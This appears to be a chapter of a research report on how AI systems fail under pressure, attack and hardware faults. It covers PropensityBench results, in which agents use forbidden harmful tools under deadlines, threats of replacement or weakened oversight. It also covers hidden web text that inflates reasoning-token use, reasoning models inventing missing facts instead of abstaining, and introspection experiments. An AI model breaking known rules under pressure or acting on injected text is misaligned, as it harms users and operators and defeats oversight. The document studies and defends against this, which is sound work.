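A shortage may also affect whether an agent obeys its rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs in areas such as computer security and biology. Each job had a safe tool and a forbidden one that would achieve the same result. The instructions named the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would do. The safe tool always failed, with a message that the fault was in the system, not the agent's request.

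The agent first had up to 12 turns without pressure. It then received 12 increasingly urgent messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. In some tasks, the deadline shrank from over six months to under an hour. In others, the agent lost computing power, memory and communication until it had only one tool call left. The remaining tasks used financial losses, threats to replace the agent, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Pairing each of the 979 scenarios with all six kinds of pressure made 5,874 tasks.

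On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% by the end of the messages that applied pressure. These averages cover six kinds of pressure, not only deadlines and scarce resources, and every kind raised the rate. When asked directly, the models identified the tool as forbidden more than 99% of the time. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average to 64.2%, although the warning still described the same harm.

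The score counts a forbidden call in any round, so part of the increase may come from having 13 chances instead of one. If *q* is the chance of a forbidden call in the first round, and every later round were an independent chance of the same size, the total would be

1 − (1 − *q*)¹³.

| Model | Without pressure | By the end | Expected from 13 equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
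| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeds its predicted value in the last column. Those predictions are too high, because a model that avoids the forbidden tool once in a scenario will probably avoid it again. Even so, repetition could explain much of the increase for some models. Over 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests the pressure mattered, but a neutral reminder might also have prompted a new attempt. Testing the models with 12 neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

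Another objection is that the scenarios are artificial. Language models wrote them, though 54 human reviewers checked whether they were realistic and coherent. In real work, a safe tool that fails usually recovers or someone repairs it, but in these scenarios only the forbidden tool could complete the task. If an agent gave up, the next message pressed it to continue. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary use. They are better evidence that a model can identify a rule correctly and still break it, since the agent could always give up.

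Developers can reduce this risk without knowing the exact rate. Software can withhold a forbidden tool, just as it can deny an email agent permission to delete. It can also accept "I could not finish this safely" as a valid result and pass the task to a person instead of repeating the demand.

### Inputs that use up computing

A single request can also leave too few computing resources for other users. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, summarizing work by Shumailov and colleagues, explains that two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of time and energy. Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to maximize the energy or time a neural network uses. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), these inputs raised energy use and delay by a factor of about 30 on language models whose inner workings the researchers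 could inspect. In a test on a commercial translation service, one input increased the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Reasoning models give an attacker more to exploit because the length of their reasoning depends on the input. Kumar and colleagues studied text that an attacker hides in a web page or a program's files, where a chatbot or agent may later read it. The text makes the model do a lot of unrelated reasoning before it answers the user's question. The number of reasoning tokens rose by a factor of up to 46 on SQuAD, a set of questions about reference texts, and up to 2.7 with images. For coding agents, the paper gives the largest factor as 12.7 in one place and 17 in another.

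Time and cost rise with the number of tokens. If a model produces 100 tokens a second, 1,000 reasoning tokens take 10 seconds, and 46 times as many take nearly 8 minutes. At the $270 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues list for GPT-5.5 Pro, the cost rises from 27 cents to $12.42. They also found that newer models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as older ones.

The attack leaves the answer correct, so an accuracy test would miss it. The user may notice only a long delay, because the service hides the reasoning and often charges a fixed monthly fee. The company running the application sees the token count and pays for the tokens. A sudden rise in tokens for ordinary questions is a useful warning sign, though a question can cause the same rise without an attack if it is hard or leaves out information needed to answer it.

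### Limits, early stopping and isolation

Kumar and colleagues report that existing defences against their attack were mostly ineffective or made the model worse at its task. A limit on tokens per request works without detecting the attack, so it still contains the damage when a filter fails, but it is hard to choose the right limit.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 legitimate questions, of which 950 need 2,000 tokens each, 40 need 10,000 each and 10 need 40,000 each. It also receives 20 requests with hidden text that would make each one use 100,000 tokens.

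| Limit per request | Tokens for honest questions | Tokens for manipulated requests | Honest questions cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 million | 2.0 million | 0 |
| 40,000 | 2.7 million | 0.8 million | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 million | 0.2 million | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 million | 0.04 million | 50 |

A limit of 40,000 tokens removes most of the waste without cutting off any honest requests. Lowering it to 10,000 saves another 0.9 million tokens but cuts off the ten hardest questions, which may be where users most need a reasoning model. In practice, the choice is harder than in the table, because honest and manipulated requests overlap in length and the service doesn't know in advance how many tokens a question needs.

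Early stopping can save tokens without setting the same limit for every question. For example, the software could prompt the model for a provisional answer after every 1,000 tokens and stop when three answers in a row agree. If hidden text has added a long, unrelated problem, the answer to the user's question may stop changing early. But a model can repeat a wrong answer several times before correcting it, as s1-32B might have done with "raspberry". Requiring more matching answers makes stopping on a wrong one less likely but uses more tokens.

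Isolating users from each other keeps one user's long request from holding up everyone else's, without cutting off the reasoning. Suppose a server produces 1,000 tokens a second, and a request for 2,000 tokens arrives just after one for 100,000. If the server handles them in order, the short request takes 102 seconds. If it alternates between them, the short one takes about 4 seconds, and the long one finishes after 102 seconds instead of 100. Many long requests could still fill the server, so it also needs to limit each user's share of its capacity.

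When the harmful text comes from a web page, a per-user quota counts the wasted tokens against a user who did nothing wrong. The service could pause at a moderate limit, tell the user that the question is using far more tokens than usual, and offer a choice between a provisional answer and a longer wait. If it moves long requests to a separate queue with its own share of computing power, a hard question can finish without delaying short ones.

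## Whether a language model can tell that it is impaired

When a reasoning model hits its token limit, the failure is usually visible because the answer stops short or never appears. A fault in the computers that run a model can be harder to detect, since the answers may stay complete and fluent while their quality drops. The model, its operator or its users could notice the decline, and in two well-documented cases at Anthropic, the users noticed first.

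### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some answers from Claude models worse in August and early September 2025.

One was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a context window of 1 million tokens, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.

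From August 25, a separate fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context. A reply to an English question could contain a Thai greeting, and a program could contain an obvious syntax error. A compiler bug that surfaced at about the same time could remove the most probable token from consideration. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company did not say what share of requests either fault affected.

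Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, but both faults in choosing tokens involved code meant to make the servers faster.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

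Averaging also hides a rare fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers this to 50% on the 0.8% of requests it affects. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.24 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. The test would need about 111,000 questions for the drop to be twice as large as the typical chance variation.

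The damage was more concentrated for users because the routing was "sticky": a person whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for the next one. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user who gets ten poor answers in a row has much better evidence of a fault than someone running a test that spreads its questions over all the servers.

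### Savings that lowered quality in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later wave of complaints to three changes, each meant to save time or tokens.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
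| Prompt limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one test |

The software should have deleted the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. The deletions were meant to save resources but probably wasted them, because they also stopped the system from reusing stored input. Anthropic believes this made customers reach their usage limits sooner.

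Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The company also found no harm from the prompt about length in several weeks of testing, and detected it only after running a broader set of tests. Meanwhile, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reports.

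### Probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers

An operator who can't wait for complaints needs to detect impairment from the answers themselves. A language model calculates a probability for every token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. But this is the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the claim is true. A model may put nearly all its probability on a bridge having opened in 1932, but divide it among "1932", "In 1932" and "It opened in 1932".

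A user can also ask the model how confident it is. The reply, such as "90%", is itself generated text and may not match the token probabilities or the model's accuracy.

The operator can instead ask the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to false answers in 2024, measures this agreement by meaning instead of wording. A program puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. In the simplest version, *p*(*C*) is the share of answers in cluster *C*, and the semantic entropy is

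*SE* = −Σ *p*(*C*) ln *p*(*C*).

Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge ten times. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1930 and one means 1923. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean 1932, the right year | 0 |
| Six, three and one | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| All mean 1930, a wrong year | 0 |

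The last row shows the method's weakness. Entropy is zero when every answer contains the same error, just as it is when every answer is right. This can happen even when the model isn't completely certain. A model that gives the same wrong year 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of giving it in all ten answers.

Repeating a request ten times and comparing the answers can miss interference, because interference often causes the same error in every answer. If a search tool has returned an outdated page, all ten answers may rely on it. If sticky routing sends all ten requests to one faulty server, the same fault may affect them all. The check works better when something else changes too, such as the server, the search result or the wording of the question. It also multiplies the amount of computing needed, so it is hardest to run when resources are short.

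### Confidence when the text contains errors

Typos can make models much less accurate. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that typos in 5% of the words lowered two older models' scores on a broad knowledge test, from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. If each model's confidence fell as much as its accuracy, a program could still use that confidence to decide when to hand the task over.

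*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) measured accuracy and confidence in models that choose an answer from fixed options. On a task that involved judging how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, typos at a rate of 20% lowered the accuracy of a model with 0.8 billion parameters by 10 percentage points and changed 17% of its decisions. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by only 0.03, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by about 7 points, matching most of the drop in accuracy. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters changed only 5% to 8% of their decisions.

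A model's confidence can become much less reliable at one level even when its average calibration error barely changes. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on original and altered French questions. When Qwen3-14B was about 46% confident, it was right 50.9% of the time on the original questions but 33.6% on the heavily altered ones. Its overall calibration error barely changed, and answers given with more than 80% confidence were right about as often as before. A program that acted only on very confident answers would have avoided most of this problem, but one that acted on any answer above 45% confidence would not.

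Noisy input can also make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. On school mathematics problems, this was 66.6% with clean text, 63.3% with common human misspellings and 57.5% when the researchers swapped letters. A separate program that read the model's internal values reached 78.1% on the misspelled problems, so those values contained useful information that the model's confidence did not reflect.

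### A guarantee that depends on similar data

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score, even a poor one, into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The operator first chooses an acceptable rate of misses, *α*, and collects *n* calibration questions with known answers. For each question, the program calculates a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right answer. It sorts these scores and takes the one at position

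*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, it returns every answer whose score is no higher than that.

With 99 calibration questions and *α* = 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.7, the program returns every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains the first two. A program could act when the set has one answer and ask a person when it has more.

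The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among their scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or poorly calibrated, although a bad model will produce large sets.

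Interference breaks the assumption about the source. Suppose typos make the model give the right answer less than 30% probability on a quarter of new questions. The sets then miss the right answer 25% of the time instead of 10%. They won't necessarily get larger, because the model may have moved its probability to a single wrong answer.

Adding noisy questions to the calibration data only partly helps, because the guarantee applies to the average over all questions. If 10% of questions are noisy, a method that includes the right answer for 94% of the clean questions and 54% of the noisy ones still reaches 90% overall. Calibrating separately for noisy questions would fix this, but the program would have to detect which questions are noisy and have enough noisy examples with known answers.

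*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found the same problem with a different guarantee, that the decisions a system accepts are right at least 95% of the time. When the researchers set each system's threshold on clean text, every system met the guarantee on clean text but failed to meet it on noisy text. Noise lowered the average accuracy of Jev, one of the models, by only 0.7 to 2.2 points, but a threshold chosen to reach 95% leaves little room for any loss. A few typos could also reverse a confident decision.

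### Questions without enough information

A model that registers doubt still has to act on it by declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer properly as asked. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked necessary information, such as a question that asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

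The researchers made some of these questions by deleting the facts from mathematics and science problems and leaving only the final question. This resembles what happens when software cuts off the start of a long text. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters.

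Training models to reason made them abstain from answering less often, by 24% on average, in a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models solved more problems, but they often invented facts missing from the question. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Giving one of them, s1.1, more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

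Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training discourage reasoning models from admitting that they don't know an answer. These models learn largely from problems with a definite answer, and only a correct answer earns a reward. The tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised create the same incentive, because they give no credit for "I don't know".

When an instruction listed the situations that call for abstention, the models abstained more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. Part of the problem is therefore how they respond when they are uncertain. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

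### Concepts inserted into a model's activity

A fault in a language model's own calculations may leave no trace in the text, unlike missing facts, which leave a gap that a careful reader could find. The model could then notice the fault only by detecting a change in its internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that tested this ability in Claude models.

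Lindsey recorded a model's internal values as it prepared to write about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words. The resulting list of numbers represents the concept. He told the model that a researcher might insert thoughts into its activity, added these numbers to the values in one of its layers, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an inserted thought and named it correctly before using the word in any other way.

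When a thought was inserted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported it in about 20% of trials. It reported no inserted thoughts in 100 trials without an insertion. Weak insertions usually went unreported, and strong ones took over the reply. When "ocean" was inserted, the model once said it detected no inserted thought, then added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey had warned the model that a concept might be inserted, whereas a real fault would come without warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes 20% of the time without an insertion and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that it had detected the particular concept.

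Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles the fault that put Thai words into English answers. He placed the word "bread" in a reply where it made no sense, and Claude Opus 4.1 then described the word as an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have compared the word with its own earlier activity, and that comparison can fail if the same fault corrupts both.

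### Objections and follow-up experiments

A model may detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has changed its internal activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which a prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that a concept had been inserted in these trials too. Even with a separate answer available for manipulation through the prompt, the models still couldn't distinguish it from a change to their internal activity.

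*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the original test with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in 53.9% of its usable replies, but it named the concept correctly in at most 13.9% at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Insertions also made it agree with some absurd statements. At one setting, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel that it had hands. Part of the detection rate may therefore come from a tendency to answer yes.

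These objections matter more for claims about self-knowledge than for detecting faults. A fault detector can be useful without identifying the cause, just as a smoke alarm is useful even if it can't distinguish a burning curtain from burnt toast. But if a model detects only that something is unusual, its operator still won't know whether to replace a server or correct the prompt, and the model's explanation may be as unreliable as "apple".

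The prompt also has a large effect on whether a model reports an insertion. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied an insertion, although its middle layers contained a clear sign of it. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

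Random noise resembles a hardware fault more closely than a meaningful concept does. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal values of eight open models for one sentence and asked each model whether anything had happened. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest noise that still let them answer easy questions, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. When the disturbance instead set randomly chosen values to zero, most did so at least 66% of the time.

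Models are much worse at detecting damage spread throughout the model. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, often with a small loss of quality. Four models gave no reliable sign that they could detect a reduction from 16 bits to 8 or 4, even when they were shown their own answers. Yet a simple program could identify the number of bits almost perfectly from the models' internal values in the early and middle layers.

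A likely reason for the difference is that Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed only one sentence of the prompt, so the models could compare it with their normal activity on the rest, whereas a quantised model has no normal activity for comparison. Izawa and colleagues trained models to judge written answers, and these models could pick out an answer from a 4-bit model in a group more than 85% of the time. When given a single answer, they identified the number of bits about 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

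### Self-report and outside monitors

Training can make self-reports more sensitive. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), trained models detected up to 95.5% of inserted concepts that were not in their training, with no false alarms on clean trials. The training also made them more easily influenced by insertions, so detecting a disturbance did not help them resist it. Izawa and colleagues trained models to report how many bits they had been quantised to, which worked for familiar quantisation methods but failed for new ones. A model might likewise fail to report a server fault that was not covered in its training.

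False alarms limit what an operator can do with these reports. Even if a model gives no false alarms in 100 trials, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Suppose it reports a fault on 20% of affected requests and 3% of unaffected ones. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, only about 5% of the reports would be correct. The operator would need thousands of fault-free trials to learn whether the false alarm rate was low enough for the reports to be useful.

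An outside monitor can make comparisons that the model cannot. The operator has records of the model's numerical precision, how much reasoning it may do and whether software has shortened its history. The operator can also send questions with known answers to every group of servers and compare the results. In the earlier illustration, the fault reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% on the affected requests. If all the affected requests go to one group of servers, 50 questions sent to that group would normally reveal the drop, whereas about 111,000 would be needed if they were spread over all requests.

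Anthropic adopted part of this approach after the faults of 2025. It began checking for unexpected characters before releasing changes, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. The problems of 2026 still went undetected, because tests detect only the kinds of decline they measure. The company then said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, which might reveal problems that appear only in long or interrupted sessions.

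Programs that read a model's internal values could catch some faults sooner, but they need access to the model and can fail on unfamiliar damage, as trained self-reports do. Customers of a commercial service usually see only the model's answers, but they can keep a few tasks of their own with known results and rerun them when quality seems to drop. They also have good reason to run these tasks when the model reports a fault, but they can't safely skip them just because it reports none.
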